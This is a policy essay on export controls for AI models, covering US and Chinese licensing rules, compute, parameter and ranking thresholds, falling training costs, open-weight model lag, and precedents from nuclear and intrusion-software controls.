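|---|---|---|---|
| A person abroad chats with a hosted model | License required | Not an export, by the bureau's past advice | Not an export |
| A foreign employee handles the weights at the developer's office | License required, waived for Mythos 5 on June 26 | Probably a deemed export, though weights have no entry on the control list | Apparently not an export, since nothing leaves the country |
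| The developer installs the model on a customer's servers abroad | License required | An export, though weights have no entry on the control list | An export that needs a license |

Export law is a poor fit for hosted chat. A license requirement based on nationality would cut off a nurse in Denmark without affecting an American terrorist's access. A rival state's intelligence service can also evade it by opening an account under an American name. The developer can refuse a dangerous request or close an account at any time, whoever the user is. Rules on safeguards and customer identity checks would address the danger more directly, and they do not require treating a model's answer as an export.

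The deemed-export rule makes more sense for the employee. Someone with direct access to the weights could copy the whole file, and according to Harvard Law Review, such access is probably a release. China's test appears to apply only once the file goes abroad, when it may be too late. But the American approach has a serious drawback. Rozenshtein points out that it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaws that worry the government, and over time make foreign talent harder to recruit.

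Installing a model on a customer's servers abroad is an export under either country's view. It resembles selling an enrichment plant, because the customer gets the means of production and not just the product. But American rules have no standing license requirement written for this case. The control-list entry for model weights was never enforced, and it was removed in November along with most of the diffusion rule. So the only export control that the United States has enforced on an AI model covered hosted access, where the legal basis is weakest.

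Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau publish the technical thresholds at which a model needs a license, using the export regulations' holding category for items that are not yet on the control list. Developers would then know in advance whether a new model was covered, instead of finding out by letter three days after its release.

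## Algorithmic progress: the falling cost of a given capability

Dangerous capabilities would still spread even if governments ended chip smuggling, protected every unpublished model and persuaded developers to stop releasing weights, because training a model of any given ability costs less every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The cost of training language models has also fallen. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

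Part of the saving comes from better algorithms, which get more learning out of each arithmetic operation, and part comes from better data, since a model learns faster from well-chosen text than from unfiltered web text. Hardware is also improving. According to Pilz and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years.

Frontier developers use these savings to train more ambitious models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year. Training the best current model therefore keeps getting more expensive, even though the cost of matching any particular past model is falling.

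### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner uses this divergence to separate two kinds of policy. A policy with a frontier target covers whichever systems are most advanced at the time, for instance to learn how quickly AI is progressing. A policy with a fixed-capability target is meant to permanently restrict one level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. Frontier policies can concentrate on a few enormous training runs, while fixed-capability policies have to cover more people and smaller machines every year.

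Toner illustrates the problem by imagining a world in which a small nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, and the uranium needs less enrichment. At first, inspectors would only have to watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. Nuclear technology did not develop this way. In AI, Toner writes, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

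Holding back a rival state is a frontier target, while keeping dangerous abilities from terrorists is a fixed-capability target.

### The formula

Let *C*₀ be the compute needed to train a model with some capability when that capability first appears, and let *g* be the yearly efficiency gain, meaning the factor by which the requirement shrinks each year. After *t* years the compute needed is

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*^*t*.

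If *g* = 3, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years, when 3^*t* = 10, and 10²⁴ after about 4.2. If frontier training runs also grow fivefold a year, they are 29 times larger after 2.1 years. A capability that once took the largest training run in the world then takes about 1/300 of the compute used in the largest run.

Cheaper hardware makes the cost fall faster. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so the cost in dollars falls by a factor of 1.4 × *g* a year, or about 4.2 when *g* is 3. At a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. Three years later, the same capability would cost about $1.8 million. These figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, whose costs may not fall at the same rate.

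### How large the yearly gain is

The value of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who analyzed hundreds of language models. It seemed reliable for a long time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other similar estimates, including a guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

Several newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews them and gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. The range is wide because outsiders rarely know how much compute a developer used, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend.

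One common method picks a level of ability, finds the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measures how fast the requirement fell. Each trend rests on only a few models, so one unusual pair can badly distort it. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a weighted average over many levels of ability and still estimates a gain of about 60× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale and, in one of its analyses, finds a gain of about 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×.

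The other method fits a statistical model to compute, release date and performance together. Ho and colleagues used this method and assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms and data at any given time, which is false. Epoch AI reports a critic's calculation that this kind of assumption could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times too high. Neither method captures much of the later stages of training, where developers now make many of their improvements. Some of the measured gain also comes from distillation, which lowers the cost of a model only after someone has paid for a stronger one.

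Two recent works give lower values. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) pools four estimates into a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Of the four, the estimate that arguably best reflects current models covers the compute needed to run a model rather than train it. It tracks how quickly open-weight models became cheaper to run at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, excluding the effect of better hardware, and gives a gain of about 3.2-fold a year. This suggests that a given capability is getting cheaper to use as well as to recreate.

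In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment instead of collecting figures on existing models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model design and a public collection of training text, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. The newest text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest design by a factor of 3.7. Upgrading both cut it by a factor of only 1.57 a year. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the run in the example, and they did not test synthetic data or the later stages of training.

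The table applies these values to the capability that first cost 10²⁶ operations and $140 million.

| Yearly gain *g* | Source | Time until the compute needed falls tenfold | Compute needed after three years | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Patel and Han, small models | 5.1 years | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | $13 million |
| 2.5 | Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5 years | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $3.1 million |
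| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $1.8 million |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 1 year | 10²³ | $49,000 |
| 50 | Epoch AI, top of the range | 7 months | 8 × 10²⁰ | $400 |

If algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year, which is the best guess, then after three years eight H100s could reproduce in about a year what had required one of the largest clusters in the world. At 50-fold a year they would need three days, which is hard to believe. Gains that large may occur briefly at the frontier, but they probably do not continue down to the scale of eight chips.

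### Gains that appear only at large scale

Experimental evidence suggests that efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain Ho and colleagues' finding that language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient over roughly a decade. They removed well-known improvements from a small modern model, individually and together, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Even with generous allowances for untested methods, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

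Most of the missing gain seems to come from the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the trend is extended to the size of a typical notable training run in 2023, the factor is about 350. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text contributed a further factor of 3.7, and it also matters mainly in large runs. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

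If they are right, the formula overstates how quickly costs fall for small groups, because *g* is lower for smaller runs. At the smallest scales they studied, algorithms improved more slowly over the decade than hardware did. Their result also strengthens the case for chip controls. A developer short of chips cannot get the full benefit of methods that work best at large scale, and may not discover them, because they look unimpressive in small tests.

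Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million weights and projected the results to runs thousands of times larger, which leaves a large gap in the evidence. Epoch AI also points out that models kept improving during a recent year in which training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale does. The protection that scale dependence offers is also weakest where training still takes a lot of compute. Nearly all the known methods work at the scale of a company or government repeating a 10²⁶ run with 10²⁵ operations. The savings in compute disappear only for someone training a model with very little compute, who would do better to wait for a larger developer to release one.

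### How far open-weight models lag

For a small group, then, the delay that matters is how long after a capability appears in a closed model it appears in an open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this delay up to December 3, 2026, with an index that scores old and new models on a common scale. For each major open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counted the days between the two.

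When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model was 64 days behind. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it was released on December 1. Earlier lags were similar, at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026.

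Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months on its own index. It averaged the lag over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, so the figure includes the waiting time between open releases. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up once its score was statistically hard to tell apart from the closed model's. If the open model must score higher, the average rises to six months. Epoch had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so there is no sign that the lag is shrinking.

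Both measurements probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Leading companies have stronger models that they don't release, so a capability may exist for some time before the measured lag begins. Open models also tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

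Even a ten-month lag is short for developers with far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored only slightly higher and used about eleven times as much compute, though its figure is speculative. If a follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute, both budgets grow fivefold a year, and both use equally good methods, the follower reaches the leader's present ability after *t* years, where (5 × *g*)^*t* = 10 and *g* is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. That takes ten months if *g* is 3 and seven months if *g* is 10. The lags on public tests are shorter than either, so followers may also be gaining from distillation, or their models may perform better on those tests than in use.

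On present trends, a government that wants to keep a given capability from everyone else therefore has less than a year before it can expect an open-weight model to have that capability. Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer and proposes using it to prepare defenses.

### Why the largest developers stay ahead

The largest developers can stay ahead even as costs fall. Pilz and colleagues point out that each improvement in efficiency has two effects. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets everyone, including the largest developers, get more from their existing budgets. If a new method makes training ten times cheaper, a university can match last year's best model, but the company that built that model can use the same method to train a much better one.

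The largest developers are therefore likely to be the first to reach each new capability, including the dangerous ones. They also increase their budgets faster than others, and some of their best methods and chips are proprietary. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, by overseeing a small number of companies. Those companies can test for a dangerous capability before anyone else has it, and they can use their better models for defense, for example to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do.

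This argument is good for frontier targets but much weaker for fixed capabilities, as Pilz and colleagues largely accept. They note that a lead loses its value when further improvement makes no practical difference. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much today from having the best one. Misuse can have a similar ceiling. Once a model can guide a novice through making a particular pathogen, an attacker doesn't need a better one, and the leader's superior model helps only if it can also produce a defense. Pilz and colleagues doubt that it always can, since even a very capable protein-prediction model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped design.

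Some dangerous capabilities may also emerge entirely outside the largest developers. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. A university laboratory could train a specialized biological model with that much computation.

### Controlling ideas

If better methods keep reducing the compute a capability needs, a lasting limit on that capability has to cover the methods too. The nuclear field has a precedent in the US Atomic Energy Act, which classifies information about nuclear weapon design by default. Under this doctrine, known as "born secret", the information is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works alone and has never seen a government document.

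The doctrine has had one serious test. In March 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied largely on public sources and interviews. That September a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the doctrine is constitutional. Publication did little visible damage to nonproliferation, because readers still lacked the plutonium for a bomb. A leaked training method would do more damage, because everyone who learned it would need fewer chips.

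*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could enforce an international ban on research that advances AI. Some facts favor enforcement. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough to monitor. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster, which inspectors can find. A criminal ban would also deter investors and most scientists. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

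Small experiments are the main weakness of such a ban. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. A method is also easy to leak, because it may be small enough for a person to remember and explain.

It would be hard even to define which ideas should be secret. A law can single out bomb designs because they have almost no other use, but a better way to filter training text improves a translation program as much as a model that can help with weapons. Scher leaves the choice of what to ban to others, and considers ways to check research before publication. Researchers in high-risk fields could submit their results for review, much as the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication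 of patent applications that affect national security. Computer scientists often work in public code repositories, so reviewers would have to intervene long before a paper was finished.

Companies already withhold much of their research for commercial reasons. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. According to Pilz and colleagues, advances now spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies.

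Trade-secret law forbids stealing a method but not discovering it independently. OpenAI kept its training method secret when it introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek took 130 days to match o1 with R1, and it published R1's weights and an account of how it had trained them. Knowing that a method works helps a competitor even when every detail is secret.

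Staff are even harder to contain. California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor. The 2017 Google paper that introduced the Transformer had eight authors, all of whom had left the company by 2023, several to found AI companies. The deemed-export rule covers only disclosures to foreigners, so it does not restrict what an American engineer tells a new American employer.

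Scher expects tighter secrecy to leave outsiders with only what the open research community knows, perhaps several months behind the frontier. That would slow a new project at the start but wouldn't prevent it from making its own discoveries later. AI systems are also doing a growing share of AI research, so someone with a capable model and a modest number of unmonitored chips could rediscover withheld methods without recruiting experts.

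## How control lists describe AI: compute, parameters and rankings

A government that restricts AI models has to define which ones it means. Shipping a controlled item without a required license is an offense, so exporters must know beforehand whether they need one, and they usually have to work it out themselves. Control lists therefore describe items by properties a seller can measure. The entry for frequency changers, for example, specifies 600 hertz. The United States and China have tried to do the same for AI models, using the number of training operations, the number of weights, and a model's place in public rankings.

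### A missile entry as a model

The first entry on the Missile Technology Control Regime's list covers complete rockets that can deliver at least 500 kilograms to a range of at least 300 kilometers. The payload is roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. A rocket can fly farther with a lighter payload, so the members also consider what it could do with a different load. They refuse exports of rockets covered by this entry in almost every case.

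A fixed limit encourages manufacturers to design products just below it. Russia's export version of the Iskander missile carries 480 kilograms for 280 kilometers, and Nvidia similarly designed chips for China that fell just under the American limits. But a missile below the limit is still less useful for delivering a nuclear weapon, because its danger depends on its range and payload. The members of the Missile Technology Control Regime have also been able to keep the same range and payload limits since 1987.

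The United States was slow to write entries like this for AI. Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025) finds that most U.S. AI controls cover hardware and that the few on software are narrow.

### The American entry for model weights

The exception was entry 4E091, which the Biden administration created in the diffusion rule of January 2025. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. An executive order of October 2023 had already used that threshold to decide which training runs developers had to report.

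Exporters needed a license for every destination, but the exemptions were large. The entry did not cover published weights, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two more exemptions. Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could send their weights anywhere except to countries under an American arms embargo. The entry also left out any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, cloud companies were also to treat it as a red flag if a customer from certain countries rented computing power to train a model that the entry would cover.

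Because the entry exempted weaker closed models, the set of models it covered changed as the frontier advanced. Open-weight models trail closed ones by two to ten months, depending on the measure, so a typical closed model would have dropped off the list within a year of its release. The exemption is sensible because a license requirement cannot keep an ability from a buyer who can download a model that has it. But it also means that the entry could only delay the spread of an ability.

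Sources disagree about the entry's legal status, partly because the Commerce Department's own statements were inconsistent. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes an instruction to enforcement officials, despite the word "rescinds" in its title. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noticed that the department wrote that it had "announced" a rescission in one published version of its press release and that it had "initiated" one in the other.

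An agency can normally repeal a regulation only by issuing another. The Commerce Department sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May the GAO concluded, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect, and that the blanket decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the diffusion rule, because the government has five years to bring a case.

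The rule of November 19, 2026, ended the uncertainty by removing entry 4E091. The entry had been law for 22 months, and the department had disowned it for all but the first four. It was still law in June 2026, when Lutnick restricted Anthropic's two models by letter, but he did not rely on it. It would have been of little use to him because its exemption for American companies would have let Anthropic send the weights to most of the world.

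### China's draft catalogue

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. It added the first AI entries in August 2020, three weeks after President Trump ordered a ban on dealings with TikTok's Chinese owner. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* quotes two of them, "artificial intelligence interactive interface technology" and a technology for recommending personalized content based on data analysis. Neither description contains a number, so officials could decide case by case what each one covered. In July 2025 China added battery technologies, which CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) takes as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in them.

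The draft revision of October 16, 2026, is much more precise. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an announcement by China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry, proposes 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. Across all three fields, 14 technologies would be banned from export and 26 would need a license.

The thresholds are in an annex, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through item by item. A large model needs an export license if it meets any one of these conditions:

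- its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which for this purpose means weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The compute threshold, 10²⁶, is the same as the American one. It probably comes from the diffusion rule, which CCID, a Chinese government think tank, had translated in May 2025 as *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), hoping to help Chinese departments. The source is not certain, because American state laws had also adopted the same figure by the time the threshold was set.

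Two further conditions protect training data and do not depend on what the model can do. Chinese law has a class of "important data" and a more sensitive class of "core data", which bears on matters such as national security. Under the draft, a model trained on important data would need a license, and companies could not export a model trained on core data at all. According to 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account run by China's state broadcaster, this applies regardless of the model's size.

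The tests for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, are more elaborate. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) sets them out. An agent technology needs a license if it passes any one of the first three tests in the table or meets all the conditions in the fourth.

| Test | Thresholds in the draft |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into at least 20 steps, with 80 percent accuracy in dividing the task and 90 percent success on the steps |
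| Teamwork | At least 60 agents working at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent, with 85 percent agreement |
| Tool use | At least 200 outside tools, chosen correctly 90 percent of the time, and 90 percent success when combining three or more |
| Fast decisions | Plans 20 steps deep or runs 10 agents at once, responds within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least 10 units, and beats 90 percent of people at standard games |

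Agents that reach these levels and are built mainly for defense, core government work or critical infrastructure would be banned from export. Other entries cover the design of AI chips made at 14 nanometers or below, and the technology for linking more than 10,000 chips into a cluster.

The draft does not apply to technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A future open release would need a license, but the ministries would grant it automatically, so a company could export almost as soon as it filed. Automatic licenses would also cover Chinese companies that build and run their own data centers abroad or have chips manufactured there. Since hosted access is also outside the controls, they would mainly restrict selling the technology, licensing it privately and installing a closed model on a foreign customer's machines.

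So a Chinese developer would need full government review to install a closed model in one Malaysian hospital, but only a formality to publish the same weights worldwide. This is backward if the goal is to keep dangerous abilities from small groups, but makes more sense as protection for Chinese technology and companies. 荣 connects the draft to Manus, an agent developer that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the sale in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. The draft would give officials a standing rule for the technology in such a deal.

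One part, a registration requirement, has applied since October 16. Before exporting anything in the annex, a company must register on the commerce ministry's website and state the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price. The requirement covers sales of ownership, licenses for use abroad, and deals that put the technology's owner under foreign control. Registration is not a permit. The ministry's spokesperson, quoted by Xinhua, said companies must judge for themselves whether the annex covers their technology. 玉渊谭天 reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have both registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing.

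The ministries took comments until November 15. The catalogue was still a draft on October 28, when Token Runner checked the ministry's pages. Officials had already adjusted some of the AI entries in a version from several months earlier to keep up with the industry. The draft is also milder than it might have been. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, officials met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July and discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

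### Both lists applied to real models

The draft names no models, but *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) identifies Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as larger than 2 trillion parameters. 荣 adds Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and places DeepSeek V4 Pro in the world's top ten.

| Model | Size and release | American entry 4E091, while it existed | Chinese draft |
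|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion weights, published | Not covered, because published | Over the size limit, but excluded because published |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion, with an open version | Open version not covered | Over the size limit, but open version excluded |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion, published | Not covered, because published | Under the size limit but in the top ten; excluded because published |
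| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion, closed | Depends on its training compute | License required to transfer it abroad |

Only the closed model would face a real restriction. The three that anyone can download are outside both lists, though they matter most if the aim is to keep an ability from terrorists. A government can defend this by arguing that it cannot recall a published file. But the American entry did not restrict publishing either, and the Chinese draft would approve publication automatically.

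### Training compute

A major advantage of training compute as a threshold is that developers know it before training begins. They can calculate it from the number of chips and the length of the run, both of which they must plan and pay for. Training compute also tracks ability reasonably well across many models.

Training compute tracks ability less well between any two models. By the speculative estimates in the previous section, training took about 6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5 and about 3 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which performed similarly. On those figures, entry 4E091 would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model at the time.

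This problem gets worse over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a dangerous ability that first takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations falls below the threshold after one year. The threshold then misses models with that ability, but covers ordinary commercial models that have grown past it.

A count of training operations also leaves out the compute spent when someone uses the model. A missile's range does not depend on how much the buyer spends after delivery, but a model's performance can. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, and these models do better on hard problems when they have more time. The model with 400 billion weights in the earlier example performs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens and a thousand times as many to write a million. A user who pays for the longer attempt may get an answer that the shorter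 one would have missed, even though the model file and the number on the control list are the same.

These criteria also miss small specialized models. The 2023 executive order set a second, lower reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Neither 4E091 nor the Chinese conditions for large models include such a threshold. AlphaFold, at about 10²⁰ operations, would have been far below even that.

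An official also cannot check the number of training operations by examining the model. A laboratory can test a missile engine, but a model's weights contain no record of how many operations produced them, so the official has to rely on the developer's accounts or an outside estimate.

The European Union's AI Act uses compute more cautiously. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the developer may argue that the model does not. Officials can therefore correct some of the threshold's errors. This works because the result of crossing the threshold is extra duties for the developer. It would suit export controls less well, because an exporter with a shipment waiting needs a definite answer.

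### The number of weights

Anyone who has the file can count its weights, which makes size the easiest of the Chinese conditions to verify. It is also the least informative. Most of the largest models are now sparse, meaning that they use only a small part of their weights for each token. Training compute depends on the weights in use. A sparse model with 2 trillion weights that uses 50 billion of them at a time, trained on 30 trillion tokens, takes

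6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

less than a tenth of the compute threshold. A dense model, which uses all its weights every time, could have only 500 billion and take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations if its developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens. The first model would need a license for its size and the second for its compute, though the second is a quarter as large and does ten times as much arithmetic for each token.

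Some old models are very large, so size alone is a poor measure of capability. In 2021 Alibaba announced M6-10T, a sparse model with 10 trillion weights, which it had trained in ten days on 512 chips. The model has five times as many weights as the draft's limit, but its training used well under a thousandth of the compute limit. It is now obsolete, yet read literally, the draft would require Alibaba to get a license to export it. Google published a model that same year with 1.6 trillion weights, the same number as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

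The size limit is also easy to avoid. A developer can design a model with 1.9 trillion weights, or train a smaller one to imitate a larger one, and lose little performance. The makers of the Iskander missile, by contrast, had to reduce its range to stay within the missile limit.

### Rankings and agent tests

The top-ten condition comes closest to measuring what a model can do, and nobody has to update it as models improve. It would have covered DeepSeek V4 Pro if the weights had been secret, whereas the size limit did not. It is probably the best of the Chinese conditions for a government that wants to protect its country's lead.

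But a control based on rank gives an exporter the least certainty. A model's rank depends on what other companies release, so a firm could negotiate a sale while its model ranked eleventh and need a license by the time of delivery because a competitor had withdrawn a higher-ranked model. More often, a restricted model would become free to export as newer ones overtook it, although its abilities, including any that could help someone make a pathogen, would be the same as before.

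Leaderboards also measure different things and often disagree, and a company can fill several places with versions of one model. Developers can tune a model to score well on a public test. A company that wanted to avoid the license could tune its model to score badly, or keep it off the leaderboards. A model that nobody outside the company has tested has no rank, so unreleased systems are not covered unless they meet one of the other conditions.

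玉渊谭天 praises the draft's numbers because companies no longer have to guess what regulators want, which is true of compute and size but much less true of rankings and agent tests, whose results depend on the tasks. An agent might be able to divide a travel booking into 20 steps but not a chemistry experiment. The planning test is also easier to pass than it looks. If each of the 20 steps succeeds 90 percent of the time and every step has to succeed, an agent could need an export license even though it completes the whole chain in only 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, of its attempts.

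The test for fast decisions appears to be aimed at military systems, but 荣 points out that it may also cover Tencent's and NetEase's game-playing programs, which already beat almost every human professional at video games. The decision-making technology inside the finished games might need a license, even though the games themselves would not.

### The "intrusion software" entry

A list could instead name the dangerous function. Some entries in the Chinese draft do this. The draft bans exports of technology for AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and requires a license for technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. The Wassenaar Arrangement tried a similar approach in 2013, and its members spent years fixing the resulting controls.

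The members were responding to companies that sold spyware to repressive governments, which used it against dissidents and journalists. They defined "intrusion software" as software that is designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections, and that either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. Because they knew that security researchers write such code too, they controlled the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

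That last item caused most of the trouble. A researcher who discovers a flaw usually proves it by writing code that exploits it, then explains to the manufacturer how the code works. This explanation can count as technology for developing intrusion software. If the manufacturer was abroad, or employed a foreign engineer to fix the flaw, the researcher might need an export license to report it.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed American rules in May 2015, many companies and researchers objected. Google said it might need thousands of licenses, perhaps tens of thousands. That autumn HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications. Researchers at the contest demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can repair them. The bureau shelved its proposal, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate.

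In December 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement's members agreed to exempt technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", and narrowed the wording on software. The American version of the controls took effect only in March 2022, with a further exception for most legitimate security work. These changes separate an attacker's code from a defender's by why people share the information and with whom, rather than by a technical feature, which may not exist.

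China's entry on finding vulnerabilities covers the same kind of dual-use work. The ministry's explanation mentions no exemption for security research. It excludes products made with a listed technology, and this exclusion presumably covers a report on a flaw that an AI system found. Giving the system itself to a foreign security team would still require a license. In the Mythos case, defenders abroad needed access to the tool itself.

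### A holding category

Wassenaar took four years to amend one entry. U.S. regulations have a faster route, a holding category called 0Y521 for items not yet on the control list. The Commerce Department, with the agreement of the State and Defense departments, can add an item to this category if the item would give a significant military or intelligence advantage, or for foreign policy reasons. Mayer Brown's suggestion to publish thresholds for AI models would use this category.

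The bureau has used it for AI once, in January 2020, when it began requiring a license to export certain software to any country except Canada. The software trains neural networks to recognize objects in satellite and aerial images. The entry applied only to software that had all four of the functions it described. One was a graphical interface through which the user picks out examples of the object, so the entry did not cover a program that did the same work from typed commands. Almost no ordinary software met the description, and developers could easily design around it.

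An item stays in the category for a year, and the bureau can extend that twice if the government has proposed a control to the relevant international group. A year is very short for a missile part, but the best closed AI systems have recently stayed ahead of ones that anyone can download for less time than that.

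## Capabilities that appear without being designed

The entries on a nuclear control list describe properties that engineers chose. A centrifuge's designers decide how long its rotor is and how fast it spins, and a physicist can estimate from the drawings how much uranium it will enrich. The developer of a language model chooses the number of weights, the training text and the tasks that earn a reward. But nobody can calculate from those choices everything the finished model will be able to do, so the developer has to train the model and then test it.

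Nuclear weapons have surprised their designers too. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released about 15 megatons, two and a half times the predicted yield, because a form of lithium that the designers expected to stay inert took part in the reaction. But those designers were trying to build a bomb, whereas an AI company trying to build a better programming assistant can find that it has built a tool for breaking into computers.

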